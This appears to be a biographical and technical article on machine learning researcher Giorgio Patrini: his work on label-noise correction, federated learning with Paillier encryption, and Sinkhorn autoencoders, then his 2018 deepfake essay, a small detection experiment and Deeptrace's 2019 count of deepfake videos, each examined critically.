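# Giorgio Patrini: from machine learning research to founding Sensity

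## Doctoral research in Australia: learning from unreliable labels, 2013–2017

Giorgio Patrini is a machine learning researcher who in 2018 co-founded Deeptrace, a company that detects deepfakes. The company later took the name Sensity, and Patrini led it as chief executive and chief scientist. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Patrini's earlier doctoral research, at the Australian National University, was more theoretical. It was on how to train a program when the labels on its training examples are missing or wrong.

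### Early career

Patrini studied computer engineering at Milan Polytechnic and wrote a master's thesis on computing Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in a game from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 2012 Patrini co-founded Waynaut, a start-up whose software combined trains, flights and buses into one itinerary that online travel agencies could sell in a single transaction. Bocconi University's *Traveling Waynaut* describes Waynaut as a firm of 15 people that had raised €1.3 million from venture capitalists.

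The travel company lastminute.com later bought Waynaut. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 2015 or 2017, but 2017 is much more likely. Teaserclub's *lastminute.com* gives 2017, though Teaserclub is a data aggregator and would be weak evidence on its own. Phocuswright, a travel research company, also listed Waynaut among the innovators at a 2017 conference, with lastminute.com as one of Waynaut's early customers. It would be odd to describe lastminute.com that way if it had already owned Waynaut for two years.

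### Classifiers, labels and losses

A classifier is a program trained on examples to sort inputs into classes, such as cat and dog. Each training example has a label that names its class. The classifier gives each class a probability, and the loss measures how poorly those probabilities match the label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the average loss small. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the labelled class. If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for dog, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.223, when the label is "dog" and −ln 0.2, or 1.609, when it is "cat".

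If the animal really is a dog and the label "cat" is a mistake, the prediction was good but the loss is still large, and training will move the classifier towards the wrong label. Such mistakes, called label noise, are common in large datasets. Experts cannot label millions of images by hand, so researchers pay non-experts to do it, or collect images from a search engine and use the search term as the label. Labels can also be missing, or available only as totals for groups. Training under any of these conditions is called weakly supervised learning.

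### The thesis: one statistic in place of the labels

Researchers had mostly treated each kind of bad label as a separate problem, with its own loss and training algorithm. Patrini's doctoral thesis, *Weakly supervised learning via statistical sufficiency* (2016), supervised by Richard Nock and Tiberio Caetano, proposed a common two-step procedure. The first step is to estimate from the poor labels a statistic that summarises everything about the true labels that training needs. The second is to train with a loss that uses the labels only through that statistic. In slides with the same title from August 2016, Patrini explained that he wanted machine learning to be "less like a bag of tricks" and more like engineering.

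The procedure depends on a piece of algebra that Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss Factorization, Weakly Supervised Learning and Label Noise Robustness*, worked out in general form. Take two classes and code the label y as +1 or −1. Take also a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight and adds up the results. Write this sum as θ·x; its sign gives the predicted class. Many losses depend only on the product z = y(θ·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Any such loss ℓ splits into two parts:

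ℓ(z) = ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] + ½[ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z)]

Swapping the label turns z into −z. The left-hand bracket does not change under the swap, so computing it requires no label at all. All the information about the label sits in the right-hand bracket, and for a large family of losses this is just a straight line, az, with a constant. For the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−z), the constant a is −½. For the square loss, (1 − z)², it is −2. Averaging over the whole dataset then gives

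average loss = average of ½[ℓ(θ·x) + ℓ(−θ·x)] + a(θ·μ), where μ is the average of yx.

Labels enter only through the vector μ, called the mean operator, which has one entry per feature. Fitting a linear classifier to a dataset with a million labels and 100 features therefore requires only 100 numbers in place of the labels. The hinge loss, a popular choice, does not split in this way, and the classifier must be linear or a kernel method, which is closely related.

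Existing training algorithms need little change to use an estimate of μ. The standard one, stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights after each example. The adapted version uses each example twice, once with each label, and includes a fixed multiple of μ in every update.

When labels are noisy, the method estimates μ with a corrected average. Let p₊ be the share of true positives that carry a negative label, and p₋ the share of true negatives that carry a positive one. Replacing each observed label y with (y − (p₋ − p₊)) / (1 − p₋ − p₊) before averaging gives the right μ in expectation. Patrini and colleagues tested this on eight small public datasets. They set the noise rates themselves and gave them to the algorithm. With light noise, the method did about as well as ordinary training. With p₋ at 20% and p₊ at 49%, which made the labels of true positives almost random, it cut the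 error from 45% to 20% on the "australian" dataset and from 54% to 25% on "ionosphere", but brought no gain on "german".

Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that for a wide class of convex losses, one can construct a dataset on which even mild noise ruins the classifier. Patrini and colleagues regarded this as a worst case. They used the same algebra to show that for any loss whose odd part is a straight line, the damage is at most proportional to the noise rate times the length of μ. The effect of noise therefore depends on the dataset, and on many datasets it is modest.

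### Learning from group proportions

Patrini had already used the mean operator in an earlier problem, where no individual labels exist. In his talk *Learning from Aggregates*, Patrini (2015) gave the example of predicting whether one person, Alice, is unemployed. The available data are unlabelled records of individuals' online behaviour and published unemployment rates for groups of people.

In *(Almost) No Label No Cry* (2014), Patrini, Nock and colleagues estimated μ from such rates. The data give the average features of each group's members and the proportion π of positives. The group average must equal π times the average of the positives plus (1 − π) times the average of the negatives. This gives one equation with two unknowns per group, so there is no unique solution. An earlier method, Mean Map, got around this by assuming that positives have the same average features in every group,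 and that negatives do too. This is often false. For example, unemployed people in a city may behave quite differently online from those in a farming district. Patrini and colleagues used a weaker assumption, favoring solutions in which similar groups have similar class averages, and found the best one with ordinary linear algebra. A further algorithm starts from the resulting classifier, then alternates between choosing individual labels that agree with the known proportions and refitting the classifier.

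The most striking test used census records of 299,285 people. Given only the proportion of positive labels in each of five racial categories, the best variant reached an AUC of 89.9, against 94.3 for a classifier trained on all of the roughly 200,000 individual labels. (AUC is the chance, in percent, that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative; guessing gives 50.) But when Patrini and colleagues grouped the same people by country, the same variant scored 52.1, and no variant passed 77.5. Without individual labels, a user would also struggle to know which variant to trust.

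The good results still raised a privacy concern. Statistical offices and hospitals publish group totals partly because totals seem to protect individuals, but the paper warned that accurate totals may not protect them when combined with detailed individual features. Patrini also worked on privacy in other research during those years, including the third application in his thesis, learning from datasets held by different organisations.

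### Correcting the loss of a neural network

Deep neural networks, which by then dominated image recognition, do not fit the two-step scheme directly. Only the last of a network's many layers acts as a linear classifier, and its inputs come from earlier layers whose outputs change throughout training, so computing μ once at the start is not enough. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Alessandro Rozza of Waynaut and colleagues therefore corrected the loss during training. The paper appeared in its final form in 2017 and became Patrini's best-known technical work.

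It describes the noise by a transition matrix, T, a table giving the probability that an example of each true class carries each possible label. For cats and dogs it might look like this:

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The table is based on the strong assumption that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a blurred photo of a dog is as likely to be labelled "cat" as a sharp one. Patrini and his colleagues called this an approximation, reasonable when classes are so alike that amateurs confuse them regardless of the picture, as with dog breeds.

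**Forward correction** changes the prediction before computing the loss. The network predicts the true class, but the dataset's label is noisy, so the method converts the output into a prediction of the noisy label by multiplying it by T transposed (T with rows and columns exchanged). With the earlier prediction of 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for dog, the probability of the label "cat" is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, and that of "dog" is also 0.5. If the label is "cat", the loss falls from 1.609 to −ln 0.5 = 0.693, so the network incurs a smaller loss for disagreeing with a label that is quite often wrong.

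**Backward correction** changes the losses and leaves the prediction alone. It takes the loss for every possible label, here 1.609 for "cat" and 0.223 for "dog", and multiplies this list by the inverse of T. The inverse has rows (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.8, 1.8), so the corrected losses are 1.887 for "cat" and −0.886 for "dog". A corrected loss can be negative because only the average over noisy labels has to match the clean loss. If the animal is a dog, the label is "cat" 40% of the time and "dog" 60% of the time, so the average is 0.4 × 1.887 − 0.6 × 0.886 = 0.223, the loss that a correct label would have given. If the animal is a cat, the same calculation gives 1.609, again the clean value. This holds for any number of classes because averaging over noisy labels multiplies the losses by T, which cancels the inverse.

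Backward correction has the stronger guarantee, because on average it reproduces the clean loss for every possible prediction. Forward correction guarantees only that the best classifier under the corrected loss is also the best one under clean labels. Both guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited data. In practice, forward correction gave better results. Patrini and colleagues suspected that this was because the entries of the inverse matrix used in backward correction can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes training unstable, whereas forward correction works only with ordinary probabilities.

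Both corrections need T, which is usually unknown. The paper estimates it without any clean labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the noisy labels. Its outputs then approximate the probabilities of the noisy labels.
2. For each class, search the data for the example to which this network gives the highest probability of that class's label.
3. Treat that example as a certain member of the class, and copy the network's full output for it into the corresponding row of T.
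4. Train again with a corrected loss.

For a picture that is unmistakably a dog, the first network should output about 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". Because the animal is not in doubt, any uncertainty in the output must come from the labelling, so these two numbers form the dog row of the table. The method works if every class has such near-certain examples and if the first network models the noisy labels accurately. Patrini and colleagues thought the second condition was harder to justify.

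### What the tests showed

Most of the tests added artificial label errors to clean datasets. In CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes, they relabeled trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats, each with probability 0.6. The other five classes kept their correct labels. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in groups of five, they relabeled images in each class as the next class in the group, also with probability 0.6. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

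| Training method | CIFAR-10, 32-layer network | CIFAR-100, 44-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.6 | 17.1 |
| Backward, T known | 74.3 | 36.8 |
| Backward, T estimated | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| Forward, T known | 87.6 | 68.4 |
| Forward, T estimated | 77.6 | 15.9 |

With T known, forward correction came close to training on clean labels, which gave 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.5% on CIFAR-100. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are not small. The benefit was smaller under lighter noise. At a flip probability of 0.2, forward correction with T known scored 89.9% on CIFAR-10, against 89.0% without correction, and 68.1% on CIFAR-100, against 63.5%.

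On CIFAR-100 with the heavier noise, estimating T eliminated the gain from correction. Patrini and colleagues attributed this to heavy noise combined with few images per class (500). The design of the noise suggests a more basic reason, because 60% of beavers were relabelled as dolphins while only 40% of dolphins kept their own label. A beaver was therefore more likely than a dolphin to be labelled "dolphin", so step 2 above would pick the wrong animal however much data it had. To rule this out, each label must be more likely on its own class than on any other, a condition stated in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026). On CIFAR-10, only the swapping of cat and dog labels violated this condition. A test on film reviews, with two classes and up to 40% noise, met it, and one of the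 networks scored 84.2% with T estimated, compared with 84.7% with T known and 71.4% without correction.

The most realistic test used Clothing1M, a million clothing images in 14 classes with real labelling errors, plus 50,000 training images with clean labels. The final accuracy was 80.38%, against an earlier best of 78.24%. Little of this gain can confidently be credited to loss correction. The earlier result came from an older type of network. When trained on the clean images alone, the newer type scored 75.19% and the older type 72.63%, a gap larger than the improvement over the earlier best. Patrini and colleagues also took T from the clean labels rather than estimating it by their own method, and then trained the network further on the clean images. Before that further training, the network scored 69.84% with forward correction and 68.94% with no correction. They did not have time to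 give the uncorrected network the same further training, so the correction's contribution to the final result cannot be isolated.

### How later research relaxed and used the method

Other researchers soon tried to remove the need for near-certain examples, which the later literature calls anchor points. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) offered a way to learn T without them. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) presented a method that learns T and the classifier together. To make some of the tests harder, the experimenters removed the likely anchor points from the usual datasets. These were the 40% of handwritten digits, or 10% of CIFAR images, in each class with the highest estimated class probabilities.

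The assumption that errors depend only on the class was harder to drop. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2021) points out that annotators mislabel a dog that resembles a wolf far more often than a typical dog. Their method gives each image its own probability of being confusing, and training alternates between guessing the true labels and updating both these probabilities and the classifier.

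In 2026 the method is still in use and is a standard point of comparison. De Juan and colleagues describe anchor points as still the most common way to estimate T, and list newer uses for the matrix: training image generators on noisy labels, building fair classifiers from biased data, and producing sets of candidate answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. They also identify a weakness in step 3, which takes a whole row of T from the network's output at a single example. In bad cases, the error in such an output shrinks extremely slowly as data grow, and more slowly the more features there are. For each class, their replacement selects a group of examples that carry that class's label as uniformly as possible and counts the labels within the group. Halving the error then takes about four times as much data, apart from a bias that depends on how pure the group is. *Noise-Aware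 Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) instead estimates T with a model trained on a subset of clean examples.

Until recently, most critics saw this estimation step as the main problem. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) also argues that T is hard to estimate accurately in real settings. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*. They trained for a long time using forward correction and found that, even with the true T, accuracy peaked early and then fell back to the level of training without correction.

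Their explanation is that a large network eventually memorises its training set. With the probabilities in the cat and dog table, the forward-corrected loss for a single picture labelled "cat" is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the output is certainly cat, and −ln 0.4 = 0.916 if it is certainly dog. A network that can fit each picture separately therefore learns to output "cat" even for a mislabelled dog, just as it would without the correction. T helps only while the network is still fitting patterns shared by many pictures, because the correct labels on similar dogs can then offset the wrong one. Patrini and colleagues trained for 120 passes over CIFAR-10 and 150 over CIFAR-100, so their results do not show how longer training would have affected the gains.

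Some recent methods do not use T. In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) class forward and backward correction among the "classical approaches" and instead learn a trust score for each training example. The score falls when the network's prediction keeps disagreeing with the label. They designed the method for medical images, where a hospital may want to know which labels to check. A transition matrix cannot identify those labels because it describes error rates for whole classes.

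## Privacy research, generative models and the 2018 essay on digital forgery

### From NICTA to Data61

During his doctorate Patrini also belonged to NICTA (National ICT Australia), a computing research organisation that depended on federal money. In 2014 the Australian government decided to end that funding from mid-2016, and NICTA looked for other backers without success. CSIRO (2015), the national science agency, announced that NICTA's researchers would join some of its own in a new unit called Data61. Information Age's *CSIRO NICTA merger goes ahead* reported speculation that up to 200 jobs might go. There were 13 redundancies, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *Data61 transfer complete* (2016).

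At Data61, Patrini worked in N1 Analytics, a Sydney group that built software for training models on data from several owners who could not show it to each other. Patrini's interest in privacy went back to the thesis. In *Bridging weak supervision and privacy aware learning via sufficient statistics*, Patrini, Nielsen and Nock considered a case where only the labels are secret, such as the criminal records of people with public social media profiles. Because the labels affect training only through the mean operator μ, whoever holds them can add random noise to μ and release the noisy μ instead of the labels. With suitably scaled features, changing one person's label moves μ by at most 2/n, where n is the number of people, so a little noise hides any one label in a large dataset.

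### Adding encrypted numbers

N1 Analytics mostly relied on encryption rather than noise. It used the Paillier scheme, in which anyone can encrypt a number with a public key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. For example, a toy version using the primes 3 and 5 might encrypt 2 as 158 and 3 as 154, depending on a random choice made each time. The product of 158 and 154 is 24,332, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 225 (the square of 3 × 5), and 32 decrypts to 5. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

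Anyone can therefore add encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, without learning the encrypted values. This method cannot be used to compute the encrypted product of two encrypted numbers.

This is enough for simple federated learning, which trains one model on several parties' data without pooling the raw data. Patrini's blog post *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 1)* (2017) uses the example of 442 diabetes patients, with 50 reserved for testing and the rest divided among three hospitals. In each round, the first hospital calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its own patients, encrypts these changes and passes them on. The other two hospitals add their own encrypted changes. A server with the private key decrypts only the total and sends it back to all three.

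After joint training, the hospitals' prediction errors were 5% to 8% lower than with their own data alone. However, each model had trained locally for 50 rounds before the 50 joint rounds, so part of the improvement may come from longer training. In a follow-up, *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017), N1 Analytics encrypted the model instead, so that a data owner could apply it without seeing its weights or revealing the data.

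### One model from two organisations' records

The hospitals held the same kinds of facts about different people. In *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*, Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), including Patrini as one of seven equal authors, addressed the harder case in which two organisations hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank and an insurer might want to predict fraud by customers they share, when only the bank knows who has committed it.

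The companies first have to match their records without exchanging names. Each breaks a customer's name, date of birth and other identifiers into short fragments, and a scrambling function maps every fragment to positions in a string of bits. "Klara Jovel" and "Clara Jovel" share most of their fragments, so their strings are similar. A third party, the coordinator, compares the strings and pairs the closest ones. It then gives both companies a new row order that lines up the matched customers, plus an encrypted list with a 1 for every matched row and a 0 for every other. Neither company can read this list. If one of them were a hospital, a match alone could reveal that someone was ill.

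Training uses logistic regression, a linear classifier with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−z). Paillier encryption cannot handle logarithms or exponentials, so Hardy and colleagues replaced the loss with the approximation ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8. Each customer then contributes the following to the gradient, the list of numbers that determines how the weights change:

m(¼θ·x − ½y)x

Here m is the encrypted 1 or 0, x the customer's features, θ the weights and y the label. The score θ·x is the bank's part plus the insurer's part. The bank therefore computes a quarter of its part, subtracts half the label, multiplies the result by m and sends it to the insurer. The insurer adds a quarter of its part, also multiplied by m. Each company multiplies the encrypted total by its own features and sums the results over all customers. The coordinator decrypts only these sums, updates the weights and starts the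 next round.

The approximation is accurate only near z = 0. At z = 1 it gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313, but at z = 4 it gives 0.693 and the true loss is 0.018. Hardy and colleagues rescaled the features to reduce this problem, and on nine public datasets accuracy and AUC changed by at most 1.8 points. The privacy protection depends on everyone following the procedure and not colluding. A coordinator working with the bank could decrypt the insurer's messages.

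*Privacy-preserving entity resolution and logistic regression on encrypted data* (Patrini, Djatmiko and colleagues, 2017) reported a commercial deployment on data with up to millions of rows and hundreds of features, although encryption slowed training roughly a hundredfold. CSIRO has offered other organisations a platform of this kind and, in *Confidential Computing*, describes it as losing no accuracy through encryption.

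### What matching errors do

Matching by similarity sometimes attaches one customer's insurance record to another customer's bank record. Hardy and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first formal analysis of how such errors affect training, and found that errors between classes can do much more damage than errors within a class. The mean operator μ, the average of yx, helps explain this, because labels again affect the approximate loss only through μ. Swapping the insurance records of two honest customers leaves μ the same, while swapping those of an honest customer and a fraudster changes it. A swap within a class can still do some harm, because it disturbs the relation between the bank's features and the insurer's.

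They also proved that, with enough data, matching errors do not change the predicted class of customers whom the ideal classifier places far from the boundary between classes. In the worst case, though, this holds only if the number of swaps stays below about the square root of the number of customers, or 1,000 for a million customers. A 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong links and at least 5,000 swaps, so the guarantee would apply only if the wrong records closely resembled the right ones.

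The experimental results were better than this worst case. Hardy and colleagues took about 160,000 loan records, added invented names and other identifiers with typing errors and gaps, and divided the 12 features between two parties. About 1% of the links were wrong, but accuracy and AUC stayed within 0.1 points of those of a model trained on perfectly linked data. This was a fairly easy test because a linear model with a dozen features has few weights to learn and there was plenty of data, so a larger model might lose more accuracy.

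### Generative models in Amsterdam

Patrini next took a postdoctoral position with Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam, working on generative models, which learn from real data to produce similar new data. The 2017 blog post *In search of the missing signals* already shows this change of direction, surveying ways to learn from unlabelled data. In a later interview, I amsterdam's *Sensity deepfake detection*, Patrini said that much of the innovation in generative models was happening in Amsterdam.

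A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and a classifier learns to distinguish these from real images. The generator's loss is small when the classifier classifies its images as real, so each improvement in the classifier pushes the generator towards more realistic images.

An autoencoder also has two networks, but they work together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. The early face-swapping programs trained one encoder on two people's faces and a separate decoder for each person. Encoding a frame of the first person and decoding it with the second person's decoder gives the second person's face with the first person's expression.

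An ordinary autoencoder cannot reliably generate new images from random codes, because those codes may be nothing like the ones its decoder was trained on. The variational autoencoder, which Welling and Diederik Kingma introduced in 2013, adds a penalty that pushes the codes towards a known distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve). Decoding random samples from that distribution then produces new images.

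Patrini, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Sinkhorn AutoEncoders*, used a different penalty, the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total cost of moving one cloud of points onto another. They proved that

distance between real and generated images ≤ reconstruction error + γ × distance between codes and random samples,

where γ is the most by which the decoder can magnify a difference between two codes. The argument goes through the rebuilt images. Their distance from the real images is at most the reconstruction error. They differ from generated images only because the decoder started from real codes instead of random samples, and it can magnify that difference by γ at most. With the best possible encoder, the two sides are equal. Making both terms on the right small is therefore enough to make the generated images resemble the real ones.

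Finding the exact pairing of codes and samples with the lowest total cost is slow. The Sinkhorn algorithm instead splits each code's weight among several samples. It makes a table of exp(−cost/ε), then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. Suppose the codes are at 0 and 1, the samples are at the same two points, and the cost is the squared distance. With ε = 0.5, each code puts 88% of its weight on the sample at the same point and 12% on the other. A smaller ε gives a more exact pairing but needs more rounds of rescaling. Every step is differentiable, so gradients can pass through the whole calculation to train the encoder.

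The following results are for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Lower is better in both columns. The Wasserstein autoencoder was an earlier method based on the same theory.

| Method | Distribution of codes | Reconstruction error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Gaussian | 94.19 | 55 |
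| Wasserstein autoencoder | Gaussian | 65.45 | 58 |
| Sinkhorn autoencoder | Gaussian | 90.54 | 187 |
| Sinkhorn autoencoder | Uniform on a sphere | 63.97 | 56 |

With codes on a sphere, the new method produced images about as realistic as its rivals' and reconstructed the originals much better than the variational autoencoder did. In theory the method works with any distribution of codes, but it failed with Gaussian ones. In many dimensions, Gaussian samples lie in a thin shell around the origin, and Patrini and colleagues found that with a limited number of samples, the closest match comes from codes in a slightly smaller shell. The encoder learned such codes, so the decoder, trained on them, produced oversaturated images from true Gaussian samples.

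### The essay of March 2018

On 17 March 2018, while still in Amsterdam, Patrini published *Commoditisation of AI, digital forgery and the end of trust*. It opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a computer fault. Patrini then imagines CNN receiving an anonymous video in 2020 in which Kim Jong-un orders a nuclear strike. Intelligence agencies cannot determine whether the video is real, and the US president attacks first.

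Skilled people could already fake photographs with Photoshop and scenes with computer graphics. Patrini thought machine learning would let forgers work with much less skill and effort, because code was free, data plentiful and computing cheap. He also thought the results could be more realistic, especially in video and audio, because an algorithm learns what looks real by comparison with real recordings. Someone scrolling through Facebook cannot have experts examine a suspicious video the way a government can.

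Fake pornography, one of the harms in the essay, already existed, and Patrini warned that it could be used for revenge and blackmail. He also warned that courts would struggle with recorded confessions, and that people might have to prove their innocence repeatedly as fake evidence against them became free to make. Criminals would copy voices to commit fraud or give false orders to the police. The later I amsterdam interview includes an example of voice fraud, in which the head of a German energy firm's UK subsidiary paid out about €220,000 after a call in what sounded like the German chief executive's voice.

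Patrini considered the optimistic view that people would learn to distrust video, as they had learned not to believe everything in print. But people readily accept fakes that fit what they already believe, and general distrust helps the guilty, who can dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery.

### Signatures or detectors

*Commoditisation of AI, digital forgery and the end of trust* discusses digital counterparts to the hard-to-copy features of banknotes and to the pens shops use to detect false notes.

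The counterpart to the hard-to-copy feature is a camera that signs its recordings with a secret key in its hardware. Anyone can then check that a video came from that camera and that nobody has altered it since. Patrini's objections were mostly practical. Someone with access to the camera might tamper with the key, and users must also trust the system that vouches for keys. Even harmless edits, such as cropping or brightening, invalidate the signature. A video without a signature might be a fake or might come from an old camera, so the scheme works only if almost every recording device uses it. Patrini also mentioned storing times and places in a public ledger, but was unsure whether this would work. Another problem is that a camera pointed at a screen would sign its recording of a fake.

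A trained detector needs no cooperation from camera makers and works on recordings of any age. A defender can train one on fakes made with the same public tools that most forgers use. But its answer is a probability, not proof. A forger who knows the detector can add small changes that fool it, and such changes sometimes fool other detectors too. Detectors also go out of date as forgeries improve, unless someone keeps updating them. A more basic worry is that GANs use a detector to improve their fakes.

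Patrini replied that all computer security is a contest of this kind. Antivirus companies never finish their work, yet nobody concludes that antivirus software is pointless. This is a good argument that a defence need not be permanent to be worthwhile, but it does not show that detectors can keep up. A virus has to do something harmful to be of use, whereas a fake image need not contain any detectable flaw. The essay reports that experts disagreed on whether fakes would eventually become undetectable, and it predicts a continuing contest only for the short and medium term. For that period, Patrini advocated detectors as the first step.

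### The weekend experiment

To see whether detection was feasible, Patrini ran a weekend experiment with 450 photographs of about 27 people. An open-source program swapped faces between photographs of the same person, which should give unusually convincing fakes. The detector combined ten neural networks and was tested on people absent from its training images. It correctly classified 84.7% of 170 test images, half of which were fake. It also detected 84.7% of a separate set of 820 fakes.

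Ten volunteers judged 20 of the test pictures each, first at the small size the networks used and then at full size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard deviations for the volunteers.

| | Small images | Full-size images |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks combined | 84.7 | not tested |
| Five volunteers trained in machine learning or computer vision | 57.0 ± 4.0 | 87.0 ± 7.5 |
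| Five other volunteers | 48.0 ± 6.0 | 63.0 ± 17.5 |

On small images, the untrained volunteers did no better than guessing. The detector evidently found signs of manipulation that people missed at that size, but the trained volunteers slightly outscored it on full-size images.

Patrini called the experiment a proof of concept and warned that the samples were small. With 170 images, the margin of error is about five points either way. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the networks had trained on hundreds of face swaps and the volunteers had seen none. But the volunteers could learn as they went, and they saw the same 20 pictures again at full size, so their higher scores at that size partly reflect practice. Patrini expected that fakes altered specifically to fool the detector would drastically weaken it. The test also used only one face-swapping program, so it could not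 show how well the detector would work on fakes made with another.

Half of the test images were fake, a much higher share than in most image collections. Suppose instead that one image in 1,000 is fake and that the detector is right 84.7% of the time on both real and fake images. Among a million images, it would catch 847 of the 1,000 fakes, but it would also wrongly flag 15.3% of the 999,000 real images, or about 153,000. Only about one flagged image in 181 would be fake. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15.3% to below 0.09% for even half of the flagged images to be fake. The same detector would be much more useful for a single disputed video that there is already good reason to suspect, like the one of Kim in the essay.

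## Deeptrace and the measurement of deepfake abuse, 2018–2020

### Founding the company

Deeptrace began in Amsterdam in late 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sensity.ai*, some months after Patrini's weekend experiment. Patrini later told Kaptur, a website about visual technology, that 2018 had been a "tipping point", when people with no expertise could fake a face or a voice and many were doing it to harm others. He mentioned one co-founder in that interview but did not name them.

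Three colleagues wrote the company's first large study with Patrini. Laurence Cullen, a machine learning engineer, built the program that collected deepfake videos from the web and trained detectors to recognise them, according to Toptal's *Laurence Cullen*. Henry Ajder, head of communications and research analysis according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Henry Ajder*, is the first author of both the 2019 and 2020 reports. Francesco Cavalli co-wrote both reports, and in 2022 the Daily Dot quoted Cavalli as the company's chief operating officer.

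Deeptrace was a detection company, but it spent its first year counting deepfake videos. Patrini explained to Kaptur that anyone who builds a security product has to know who the attackers are and what motivates them, and that most public discussion of deepfakes had ignored this.

### The 2019 count

In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in Deeptrace's previous count in December 2018. They called the increase "almost 100%", but it is 84%, a rate that would double the total about every eight months. Better searching may account for some of the increase, because the report describes how the team counted videos for 2019 but not for 2018.

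The team collected its data in June and July 2019. It found websites devoted to deepfake pornography through web searches and links on forums, and it searched the ten most visited mainstream pornography sites for the word "deepfake". It looked for non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. On YouTube, the team counted only videos from channels that specialise in making deepfakes, because searching there for "deepfake" brings up many videos that merely discuss the subject. It checked each non-pornographic video by hand.

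| Where the team found the videos | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sites devoted to deepfake pornography | 13,254 | 90.3% |
| Mainstream pornography sites | 802 | 5.5% |
| YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion | 622 | 4.2% |

(The study does not give the last number, which is the total minus the other two.) Pornographic videos thus numbered 14,056, or 96% of the total. Videos on the four largest dedicated sites that published viewing figures had 134 million views, although the oldest such site dated only from February 2018.

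The team identified the people in the videos by extracting names from the titles, then looked up their gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a public database. Patrini told Vice that this analysis covered 7,144 videos on five pornography sites and fewer than 500 on 14 YouTube channels. All the people in the pornography were women, 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers. On YouTube, 61% were men, and politicians and business owners also appeared.

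### How much the figures can bear

The 96% figure became the study's best-known result, and it depends heavily on where the team looked. The team searched thoroughly for sites dedicated to deepfake pornography, but on YouTube, by far the largest general video site, it included only deepfakes from specialist channels. Without the dedicated sites, the pornographic share would be 802 of 1,424 videos, or 56%. That would be a worse estimate, since most of the pornography was on those sites, but it indicates how much the choice of sources matters.

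The claim that most deepfake videos in 2019 were pornographic is fairly safe, but the exact figure of 96% is not. Deeptrace found 14,056 pornographic deepfakes and 622 others. For the true share to have been below half, it would have to have missed over 95% of the non-pornographic videos and none of the pornographic ones, which seems unlikely. If it had missed nine out of ten non-pornographic videos and no pornography, pornography would still have made up 69% of the total.

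The total of 14,678 is less reliable. All the sources were on the English-language internet, as Patrini acknowledged in the foreword, which also appeared separately as Deeptrace's *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019). The count left out videos shared in private messages or closed groups, where someone might well share a fake of a classmate or a former partner. The total could also be too high, because the team counted some videos on two of the dedicated sites that people may have made with ordinary editing software. The team also did not describe any step for removing copies of the same video from different sites.

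The findings about victims have a similar weakness. Wikidata lists well-known people, so a video of a private individual would usually produce no match, and the figures for gender and profession would cover almost only celebrities. Ajder and colleagues did write that deepfake pornography had already harmed private individuals, but they could not tell how many from their statistics. Their statement that deepfake pornography "exclusively" targets women is also too strong for a sample of well-known people on five websites, although men must have been rare on those sites.

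Kaptur asked Patrini how the company knew that it had found every deepfake. Patrini answered that its recall, the share of existing deepfakes that it finds, was hard to estimate because "there is no benchmark today", and that nobody else had published research that allowed a direct comparison. The same uncertainty applies to the 2019 total. A second, independent search would have helped to estimate recall. If another team had found 1,000 deepfakes and 600 of them were already on Deeptrace's list, Deeptrace's recall would be about 60%, and the true total would be nearer 24,000. But this method works only if the two searches are independent, and two teams using the same search engine would tend to miss the same videos.

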